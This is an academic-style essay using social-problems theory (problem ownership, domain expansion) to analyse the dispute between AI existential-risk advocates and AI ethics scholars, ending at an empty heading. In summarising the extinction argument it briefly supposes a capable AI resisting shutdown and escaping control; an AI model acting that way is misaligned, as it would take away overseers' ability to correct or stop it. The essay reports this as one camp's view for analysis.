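# Who Defines the Dangers of AI: Problem Ownership and Domain Expansion in the Dispute Between Existential-Risk Advocates and AI Ethics Scholars

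## How social problems get defined, and the two camps in the AI dispute

Since about 2020, two groups of researchers and campaigners have disagreed publicly about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve the most attention. One group worries mainly that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while the other worries mainly about harm that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Much of the dispute is about evidence and probabilities, but part of it is about what sort of problem AI is, which cases belong to it, and whose judgment should count.

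Sociologists have studied disputes over how to define social problems since the 1970s. They use Joseph Gusfield's term "problem ownership" for the recognised ability to shape the public definition of a problem. They use "domain expansion", a term from Joel Best's typology, for redefining an accepted problem to cover more kinds of cases. Both concepts rest on an older idea about what a social problem is.

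### Social problems as claims

Until the 1970s most sociologists took a social problem to be a harmful condition, which they identified and then explained. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse rejected this view, first in an article, *Social Problems* (1973), and then in their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They defined a social problem as the activity of people who assert grievances and make claims about a "putative" condition, meaning one that somebody alleges to exist. Schneider's *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems* repeats the book's examples of this activity, which include filing lawsuits, calling press conferences, publishing exposés and organising boycotts. Sociologists call the activity claims-making and the approach constructionist. The analyst asks who claims what, to whom and with what success. In Spector and Kitsuse's terms, the analyst studies a claim's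 viability (whether people keep it going and act on it) without judging its validity.

The alternative of defining social problems as conditions that harm large numbers of people is hard to apply. Harris (2013), in the opening chapter of *Making Sense of Social Problems*, points out that no rule settles whether 1,000 people or 100,000 is a large number, and that the parties to a live controversy often dispute whether any harm has occurred. Extinction is an even harder case because it would harm everyone but has not happened.

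Harris uses the example of public drunkenness, which can also illustrate the other terms. Suppose a shopkeeper tells the town council that drunks are ruining the high street and that the police should arrest them. The statement is a claim and the shopkeeper is a claims-maker. A frame is an account of what kind of problem this is, what causes it and what would remedy it. The shopkeeper frames drunkenness as a crime, while a doctor might call it an illness and ask for a clinic, and a priest might call it a sin and recommend prayer. The domain is the range of cases that the category covers. It might include only people who collapse on the pavement, or also students singing on the last bus. If the council accepts the wider domain, the problem it has to address grows even if people are drinking no more than before.

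Spector and Kitsuse also proposed a rough life history for social problems, which Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, summarises in four stages. Claims-makers persuade others that a concern is justified, and then that a particular response is reasonable. Once institutions have adopted a response, critics make new claims against it. Finally, some critics give up on the official procedures and build their own institutions.

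### Success and truth

Showing how a claim won acceptance neither supports nor refutes it. Harris stresses that calling a statement a claim implies neither belief nor disbelief. Spector and Kitsuse's own case makes the point well. In the 1970s American psychiatrists took up charges that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and locking them in hospitals. An analyst can trace how the charges arose and what evidence people cited for them without deciding whether they were true. (They largely were.)

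People on both sides of the AI dispute often try to explain why their opponents believe what they do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects critics' arguments that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, because it advertises the power of their products and draws regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, offers what he labels speculation about ethics scholars. He suggests that the politics of many of them, with its focus on privileged and marginalised groups, makes it hard for them to take in a risk that would kill everyone equally. Neither explanation, even if correct, changes the probability of extinction. At most, a person's motive is a reason to give less weight to claims they make without evidence.

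Constructionism has a harder problem of its own. In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch accused constructionists of "ontological gerrymandering", which means treating some conditions as mere allegations while accepting others as fact without saying so. Spector and Kitsuse had done this with marijuana, by assuming that the drug stayed the same while official opinion of it changed. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, admits the lapse but defends the strict rule it broke, that analysts should report only what claims-makers say about conditions. "Contextual" constructionists, including Best, allow evidence about conditions as background.

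The contextual version seems better for studying AI because the condition itself keeps changing. Language models in 2026 do many things that those of 2020 could not, and an analyst who attributes the whole rise in alarm to skilful campaigning ignores that change.

### The two camps

The camp that fears extinction grew up largely outside computer science departments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The camp's basic argument, as Häggström lays it out, is that machines far more capable than people are possible and may arrive soon. Their makers may fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and a capable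 system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Many of the camp's researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists conferences in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar in California (2017) as early landmarks, along with the founding of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that the field still had no independent conference and met in workshops at the big machine-learning conferences. The camp's best-known organisations include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and it has sympathisers inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

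AI ethics scholars began with systems already in use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), a critic of AI safety, names some of the founding studies: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's work on face-analysis software, whose error rates varied with skin colour and sex; Safiya Noble's book on search engines; and research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra help. The field draws on critical theory and on science and technology studies, and its members hold that harm comes from the way institutions build and use a system as well as from the model itself. They question whose values are meant when others say that AI must follow human values. Häggström lists the field's usual subjects as bias, privacy, intellectual property, energy use and misinformation spread by deepfakes. Its members favour remedies such as audits, regulation and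 giving affected people a say in design. Their main venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and their organisations include the AI Now Institute, which opened in 2017, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021.

### Why "AI safety" is a poor name for either

"AI safety" is the obvious name for the first camp, but people disagree about what it covers. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli compare current usage with the older discipline of safety science and argue that "safety" has spread to both milder harms and new kinds of harm. The choice of definition also affects counts of papers. Silva sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, limiting safety to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. This produced 2,182 papers on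 safety and 4,226 on ethics. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability, and found almost equal numbers, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. The two collections overlap only in part, so the definitions cannot explain the whole difference. Still, Silva agrees that the scope of "safety" is a matter of choice.

Publishing on safety also doesn't show that someone fears extinction. Even under Silva's narrow definition, 72% of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 papers (1.3%) have control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main subject. A language model assigned each paper a single main subject from its title and abstract, so this count will miss researchers who study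 interpretability because they fear catastrophe. The safety papers will also include many by people who simply find models interesting.

Many researchers fit neither camp, or both. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category, which suggests two separate research communities. But they also classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection as "mixed". One keyword from the other field's list was enough for that label, so the share who work seriously on both is probably much smaller. Häggström adds another group, the accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the real danger.

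From here on, "existential-risk advocates" means people and organisations who believe that AI could cause extinction or permanent loss of human control and that preventing this should come first. "AI ethics scholars" means researchers and advocates whose main concern is the harm AI does to people and groups now. "AI safety" appears only as other people's label.

### How the dispute became public

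The first public fight was over a paper about large language models, not over extinction. Gebru, who then co-led an AI ethics team at Google, wrote it in 2020 with the linguist Emily Bender and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned of the energy that such models consume, prejudice in the text they learn from, and fluent output produced without understanding. Google objected to the paper, and Gebru left in December 2020. Silva writes that Google fired her because of the paper, which is also Gebru's account; Google said that it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021, and by the end of that year Gebru had opened her own institute. Opening it resembles the last of Spector and Kitsuse's four stages, but it happened long before most governments had adopted any response for critics to attack.

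The two camps were already on bad terms, though few outsiders knew it. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, newly arrived at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities despised each other.

ChatGPT came out the same month, and in the spring of 2023 the existential-risk advocates reached a mass audience. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 33,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included a sitting member of Congress and many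 of the people who build the technology, according to Undark. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) records that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, told CNN that his worries differed from Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". A *Nature* editorial argued that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

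That summer, Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humans as the top intelligence was a graver threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres cut the addition when they quoted Hinton in 2024. Silva also left it out two years later, ending the quotation at the same word.

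Governments took up the warning within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. The declaration covered possible catastrophic harm and also mentioned bias and privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites an appeal from technology professionals who had asked the prime minister before the summit to make ethics a priority there.

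### What sociologists have made of it

Vassilis Galanos's *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019) is the closest work to a constructionist study of AI risk. It followed press warnings about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018 and traced them into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The warnings came from what Galanos calls "expanding experts", people distinguished in one field who speak with authority about another, while AI specialists were largely absent. This is close to a study of problem ownership, although its theory comes from research on expertise. There was an exception even in 2014, when Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, co-signed one of the warnings with Stephen Hawking. The finding does not hold for 2023, when Hinton and hundreds of other AI researchers signed such warnings.

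In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes rival groups, from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians", who each interpret "AI" and "existential risk" in their own way. Galanos also considers how a controversy can move towards closure when people redefine the problem, an idea close in substance to domain expansion. Fearnley and Habli instead borrow "concept creep" from psychology. An ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), treats the AI safety community as a close-knit group with its own jargon, forums and prize competitions.

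A brief search found no study that applies "domain expansion" by name to AI risk. Its use here is therefore a new interpretation that specialists in social problems have not yet evaluated.

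## Problem ownership: who has the authority to say what AI's dangers are

When a problem becomes public, reporters and officials turn to some people for an explanation and ignore others. The American sociologist Joseph Gusfield, in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), called this favoured position ownership. He borrowed the word from property because an owner can keep others out, hand the thing on, and lose it. Protestant churches owned the alcohol problem in the United States before Prohibition and later lost it to doctors and researchers who regarded alcoholism as a disease.

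Gusfield distinguished ownership of a problem from causal responsibility, which is a belief about what caused it, and political responsibility, which is the duty to do something about it. The three can fall to different parties. After a flood, people may blame heavy rain, expect the government to pay for repairs, and leave it to hydrologists to say which land is at risk. Some parties try to avoid any connection with a problem, which Gusfield called disowning. A brewer, for example, may say that drunkenness is the drinker's own affair.

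Gusfield returned to the subject in his presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems (SSSP), *Constructing the Ownership of Social Problems* (1989), where he tied ownership to jobs and public resources. An owner can influence how a state uses its laws, police and services, and a welfare state employs many people whose living depends on a problem being defined in a particular way. He took little interest in solving the problems himself. According to an obituary in SSSP's *SPT Division Spring 2015 Newsletter* (2015), he said in a 2006 interview that he would answer "Why do you ask?" if anyone pressed him for a solution.

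### The driver and the car

Gusfield's main case was drink-driving. Suppose a man leaves a bar drunk, misses a bend and dies when the steering column crushes his chest. Alcohol contributed to his death, but so did the rigid column, the unguarded bend, and a town where the only way home from the bar was by car. A policy could address any of these, but the police, courts and safety organisations that owned the problem mostly focused on the driver. The statistics reflected that focus, because officials counted a crash as involving alcohol if they found it in the driver's blood, whether or not drinking had caused the crash. Gusfield was surprised by how seldom anyone considered giving drinkers another way home.

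He accepted that drunk drivers kill people, but argued that "drunk driver" was one cause selected from a long list, and that selecting it carried a moral judgment. That judgment was oddly shallow, since the law publicly condemned the killer drunk while judges usually treated actual offenders lightly.

The other causes received attention when different people were able to make their case. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes the 1960s debate between "crash avoidance", which aimed to prevent accidents, and "crash-worthiness", which aimed to build cars that people could survive crashing in. Supporters of the second approach wanted technology that would compensate for irresponsible behaviour. Ralph Nader sided with them against the manufacturers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for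 cars. Political responsibility had moved towards the manufacturers, although drunk driving had presumably not declined.

AI ethics scholars make a similar complaint about talk of extinction. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that harm comes from the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that the letter attributed it to imagined future machines. On this view, blaming a misaligned superintelligence draws attention away from AI companies, much as blaming drunk drivers for crashes draws attention away from car makers.

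Existential-risk advocates say that AI itself would do the killing, but most of them also blame the companies for racing to build it, and many want governments to stop or slow the race. They and AI ethics scholars therefore often agree on who has political responsibility but disagree about what the companies are responsible for.

### Jurisdiction and boundary-work

Problem ownership resembles jurisdiction, a better-known idea in sociology. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes jurisdiction as a profession's recognised claim to a kind of work. Professions compete for the right to diagnose and treat a type of case, and they press their claims in the courts, in public opinion and in the workplace. A profession can have jurisdiction without owning the problem. Police officers and alcohol counsellors do most of the work on drink-driving in the United States, but in the 1980s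 the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving did much to define the problem. Likewise, an engineer who tests AI models has some jurisdiction over AI, regardless of who decided what the tests should look for.

In a 1983 article, Thomas Gieryn used the term boundary-work for the arguments by which scientists separate science from other activities to gain authority, exclude rivals or protect their independence. The physicist John Tyndall, one of his examples, contrasted science with religion or with practical mechanics, depending on which he saw as the competitor. People can use boundary-work to win either jurisdiction or ownership, and both AI camps use it. Ethics scholars call superintelligence unscientific speculation, and Hinton excluded Gebru's worries from the gravest risks when he said they were not "existentially serious".

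### Signs of ownership in AI

Ownership isn't directly visible, but Gusfield's account suggests five signs of it: having money, holding official posts, controlling venues, being consulted by officials, and having officials adopt one's categories. None of these is proof, since a rich foundation may fund people whom nobody listens to, and a minister may consult a critic for appearance's sake. The last sign seems the most telling, because a category in a law or a testing programme continues to direct attention after the people who proposed it are no longer involved.

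Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography describes how existential-risk advocates acquired some of these assets. It traces their community back to the early 2000s and examines four channels through which members recruit people and produce knowledge: web forums together with career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. To illustrate a typical path, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student still reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings, and later notices that the same ideas are influencing journalists and governments.

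Forecasting helps existential-risk advocates claim authority because it produces dates and probabilities, which officials can quote more easily than an argument. Prizes draw in outsiders. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about advanced AI. Entrants could dispute those estimates, but the fund had chosen the question. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange that November, but the existential-risk community continued its work.

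Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only one of the two camps, so their work can't show that existential-risk advocates are unusual in any of this. Ethics scholars also have mailing lists, fellowships and influential contacts, and a comparable ethnography of FAccT might produce similar findings.

The early gap in funding was large. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given roughly $300 million to AI safety by 2023. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that press reports later valued at about $665 million. Gebru's institute opened the same year with $3.7 million.

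Ethics scholars have since gained richer patrons, so philanthropic money no longer goes only to existential-risk advocates, if it ever did. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a coalition called Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Not all of that is for research on discrimination or surveillance, since the coalition also lists education and the arts. A five-year pledge can be compared only roughly with past grants and a volatile gift of cryptocurrency.

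Members of both camps have also held official posts. In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written an article calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute's American counterpart appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety in 2024. Ethics scholars entered government earlier. Meredith Whittaker, a founder of the AI Now Institute, began advising the chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, and her colleagues Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West also advised the commission. When the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held his first AI forum in September 2023, his guests included Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic auditing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

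The pause letter shows problem ownership on a smaller scale. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who signed it. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but many, like the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, were far more worried about present-day problems. Some had publicity in mind. Ricardo Baeza-Yates saw that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of affecting the public, and Joe Kwon said he would be happy with the attention to risks and regulation even if the moratorium failed. The interviewees may not be typical of all the signatories, but their signatures still lent support to a definition of the problem that the Future of Life Institute had written.

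Official categories of AI danger reflect the concerns of both camps. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its five principles. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing, that closely match the concerns of the ethics field. But the same law imposes extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk", an idea much closer to the concerns of existential-risk advocates. Roytburg and Miller see the same split between the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which in their view largely neglects bias, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which does not deal with long-term catastrophe. Their judgment of the first is a little harsh, since it has a section on bias.

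These signs suggest that neither camp owns "AI's dangers" as a whole. Existential-risk advocates have had more influence over what governments test for in the most capable models, while ethics scholars have had more over laws governing decisions about jobs and loans. As of 2026, companies and governments also do much of the defining themselves.

### How separate the two research communities are

Divided ownership is easier to sustain if the owners seldom work together. To measure whether safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, this search had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read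 each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that were safety keywords. A paper that scored 1 was pure safety, one that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Authors got scores from their papers in the same way. The author network links people who have written together and leaves out anyone with only one paper.

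Overall, 83.1% of collaborations are within one camp, a higher share than for safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%) alone. The total is higher because a link between the camps counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author in the calculation belongs to one camp or the other, so the calculation must either leave out the 51% of authors whom Roytburg and Miller class as mixed or assign each of them to a side. The same figures imply that about half of all links would fall within a camp by chance. The difference between 50% and 83% is large, but less striking than the 83% figure alone.

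Part of that gap comes from the method, which labels authors by their papers. Two people who have only ever published together must therefore get the same label, however willing they are to work with the other side. Roytburg and Miller test for significance by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks the link between co-authorship and labels and so can't correct for it.

Their claim about links between the fields is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of them. But the reported results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist in this network even without the two camps, because a few prolific people connect the rest.

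The distances between authors are also modest for what Roytburg and Miller call a schism. They give the share of pairs who can reach each other through a chain of co-authors:

| Steps in the chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A randomly chosen ethics researcher and safety researcher are more likely to be connected at five steps than two randomly chosen ethics researchers are. The connection rate between the two fields is below the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled, so the fields are somewhat separate. But ethics researchers seem to be about as loosely connected to each other as they are to safety researchers.

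The keyword lists give further reason to doubt that half of the established researchers work on both subjects. "Explainability" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "transparency" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords. A researcher who writes one paper on explaining loan decisions and another on regulating superintelligence could be classified as mixed for reasons that have little to do with either camp's concerns. People who publish more also have more chances to use a keyword from the other list incidentally. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, which suggests that far more people move between the topics than combine them in one paper.

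Conference papers may also underrepresent the existential-risk community. The collection includes 1,349 papers from FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society, both of which belong to the ethics field. It contains no web forums or preprints, where, according to Ahmed and colleagues, much of the existential-risk community's thinking takes place. The study supports the claim that the two fields have separate social circles reasonably well, but it is poor evidence of which field the public listens to.

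### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

The charge that talk of extinction suits the technology companies has four premises.

1. AI companies want to postpone binding rules on the products they sell now.
2. Rules against extinction would apply to future systems, so they would cost the companies little today.
3. Officials have limited time, so work on extinction delays work on present harms.
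4. Company leaders promote talk of extinction for this reason.

The first premise has good support. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the United States Senate for a licensing system for powerful models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, which would have affected products already on sale. Companies normally want lighter rules, whatever they believe about existential risk.

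The fight over a California bill is evidence against the second premise. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have let the state sue them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies would have had little reason to fight the bill if rules about catastrophe were a harmless diversion. A critic can answer that vague warnings delay regulation and that companies resist only once a warning turns into a bill. That is possible, but the existential-risk advocates who wrote this bill would still have been working against the companies rather than for them.

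The third premise is the distraction argument, which needs evidence about how attention shifts. The fourth, that self-interest explains the warnings about extinction, is hard to reconcile with the open disagreement inside the industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed extinction fears as preposterous, and many investors thought such talk was bad for business. The ideas are also older than the interests that supposedly explain them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI began, and worry about superintelligent machines was among the founders' stated reasons for starting it.

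Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a different accusation in an October 2023 *Australian Financial Review* article that *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* cites. He said that big technology companies were using the fear of extinction to obtain heavy regulation that would hurt their smaller and open-source competitors. The companies in Ng's account want more rules, while those in the first version want fewer. Both accounts could be true of a firm that wants rules it can help to write, but not every lobbying position can be treated as confirmation.

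A claim about selection still seems defensible. Companies did not invent the fear of extinction, and many who voice it are plainly sincere. But a company can choose which sincere people to hire, fund and invite to meetings, and it has reason to prefer those whose remedies it can accept. This would give some advocates a better hearing than others without anyone having to lie.

### The argument from lineage

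Gebru and Torres also attack the existential-risk advocates' claim to ownership by tracing where their ideas came from. "The TESCREAL bundle", published in 2024 after Gebru had given a talk on the argument, groups seven movements under an acronym of their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the seven share members and ideas and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do almost any mental task) comes from these movements' hope of a perfected posthuman future, and both the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it share that hope.

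The first reply is that intellectual ancestry proves little. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists too, and nearly every study of algorithmic bias uses statistical methods they developed. Critics also dispute the grouping itself, which Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 lumps together people who disagree about most things that matter. Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, and an accelerationist who wants it as soon as possible may have read the same books when they were young, but grouping them by their reading hides their disagreement over whether to build AGI, which governments have to decide on.

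Another argument in the paper doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can't test a system for safety unless they know what it is for, and that AGI by definition has no particular purpose. They prefer systems with a defined task, a recommendation many existential-risk advocates would accept. But they use the history of eugenics to persuade readers that one camp is unfit to define the problem, which is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense.

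### Claims-makers who get no hearing

Everyone mentioned so far can get a letter published, and the sociologist Tony Christensen objects that constructionists nearly always study such people, whom he calls top-dogs. They take for granted a model in which claims-makers trust the authorities they appeal to, are free to speak, and make their claims in words. Researchers then find their cases in newspapers, court records and parliamentary debates, which favour respectable speakers. Each new case fits the model because researchers used the model to find it. Christensen considers the resulting studies incomplete rather than false. He says that someone who fears the police or the state may complain in ways that a professor fails to recognise as a complaint.

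In the AI dispute, Gebru and Yudkowsky can both reach a large audience, although Gebru lost a job and Yudkowsky has no degree. The Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI's contractor, for less than $2 an hour, were unknown to most people until a *Time* investigation in January 2023. Some of them petitioned Kenya's parliament that summer about their treatment. But someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a welfare algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved, and if so can't make a claim about AI. Ethics scholars often speak for such people, which is valuable, but the scholars then own the problem and the people affected appear as examples.

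Christensen's objection also affects the five signs of ownership. Money, posts and invitations measure success only for people who want them. After Google dismissed a second leader of its ethics team in 2021, FAccT suspended the company's sponsorship, so its smaller budget was partly its own choice. Some activists would take a seat at a government summit as a sign that the government had co-opted them.

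The objection is hard to test, since a claim that nobody recognises leaves little evidence. But it gives a reason to doubt that social problems compete in a free market, where anyone can make a claim and audiences choose the best. Christensen notes that in this market model, successful claimants then increase their share through domain expansion. Groups that don't get a hearing can't do this, because they have no accepted problem to expand.

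## Domain expansion and the concepts it is confused with

A group campaigning about an accepted problem can enlarge it by arguing that it includes further cases. Best introduced the term domain expansion for this in *Threatened Children* (1990), a study of American campaigns about dangers to children. In *Beyond Case Studies* (2015), he suggested that it attracts claims-makers because persuading people that an unfamiliar thing is wrong takes a whole campaign, and it is probably easier to persuade them that the thing belongs with what they already condemn. For example, claims-makers can argue that something is child abuse because it harms children.

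The category of child abuse grew in roughly that way. In 1962 the paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues described the "battered-child syndrome", meaning serious injuries that parents or carers inflicted on young children. Physical abuse and neglect gained recognition in the 1960s and child sexual abuse gained attention in the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Family Violence and Family Violence Interventions*. The federal definition in the National Academies' *New Directions in Child Abuse and Neglect Research* (2014) also covers serious emotional harm, sexual exploitation and a carer's failure to act. Adults did all these things to children long before 1962, but few people called them abuse.

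A wider category also changes what institutions do. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) describes one mechanism based on emotion and another based on commitment. Words such as "abuse" and "racism" provoke emotions that make people pay attention. Commitment can work without emotion. A university rector who feels nothing on hearing "sexual harassment" must still deal with a complaint that uses the phrase, because the university has publicly promised to act on sexual harassment. Similarly, once psychologists accepted compulsive gambling as an addiction, researchers already committed to studying addiction had a reason to study gambling. Commitment seems more important in AI policy, where the wording of a law or a company's rules can affect what people work on for years.

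Widening a problem's definition also has drawbacks. Kitsik cites experiments by Dakin and colleagues, who found that people shown marginal examples of a harm rated it as less serious than people shown typical ones did. Widening can also alarm opponents. Best points out that advocates may start with a definition that almost everyone can support and plan to widen it later, and that opponents who suspect this will call the first proposal a foot in the door.

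*Social Movement Growth, Domain Expansion, and Framing Processes* (Jenness, 1995) examined 32 anti-violence projects run by gay and lesbian organisations in the United States. The projects documented attacks, helped victims, ran public education campaigns and sent out street patrols. Many Americans already saw violence against women, children and racial minorities as a social problem, and the projects helped to add attacks on gay men and lesbians to that category. Jenness found that domain expansion accompanied the movement's growth and gave it a resource for framing its cause. That doesn't establish whether wider claims attracted supporters or a larger movement had more people to make claims. *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (Benford, 1997) criticised researchers for often starting from a successful movement, working back to its frames, and assuming that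 the frames explain the success.

Jenness found a similar pattern in federal hate crime law. According to *Managing Differences and Making Legislation*, the law began with race, religion and ethnicity and later expanded to cover sexual orientation and gender. But *Making Hate a Crime*, by Jenness and Grattet, shows that the concept narrowed in some respects and widened in others as it passed from activists to the police.

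### Neighbouring concepts

Categorisation is the simplest concept that people confuse with domain expansion. It places a new case in a category without changing the category's boundaries. For example, a reporter who describes last night's attack on a school as a school shooting is using the term's existing definition.

Domain contraction narrows a problem's boundaries, and Best says that sociologists have hardly studied it. In 1973, for example, the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. The psychiatrists who wanted the change argued that homosexuality had never belonged on the list, but they did not attack the idea of mental disorder itself.

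Frame extension leaves the old category unchanged and applies its frame to a problem that people regard as different. Campaigners against elder abuse borrowed much from campaigners against child abuse, including the word "abuse", but elder abuse acquired its own definitions and research and is not considered a form of child abuse. The term can mislead because scholars of social movements also use "frame extension" for a movement's attempt to attract recruits by taking up their concerns, which is closer to domain expansion.

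In a frame dispute, people argue about the nature of a problem that they all recognise. In 1993, Benford published a study of such disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas. Its members disagreed over what had caused the danger, what to do about it, and how to present their case to outsiders. He found that these disputes pervaded the movement and both hurt and helped it. The sociologist Kelsy Kretschmer describes a similar mix of views in the 1950s "Ban the Bomb" campaign, where pacifists, scientists, socialists and religious groups each had their own objection to atomic weapons.

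The quarrel between existential-risk advocates and AI ethics scholars fits this description less well than it seems to. The disarmers argued about militarism and strategy, but they all feared the same bombs. Human extinction and an unfair rejection for a job are different outcomes, so the two AI camps share a concern only if "harm from AI" counts as a single problem, and much of their dispute is about whether it does.

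"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of the meaning of words for harm. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) distinguishes horizontal creep, in which a word comes to cover new kinds of thing, from vertical creep, in which it comes to cover milder cases. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression among children toward someone weaker. People later extended the word horizontally to behavior in offices and online, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

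Domain expansion is a claim someone makes, usually to get something done, whereas concept creep can happen without anyone arguing for it. Psychologists therefore study creep by measuring how words are used. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reports that one team searched about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 and found that "bullying", "trauma" and several similar words had become more frequent, and that some had broadened in meaning. A search like this can show that a meaning has changed but not who promoted the change. Haslam's two directions are still useful for describing an expansion, because Best's definition covers both without separating them.

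### Three questions for telling them apart

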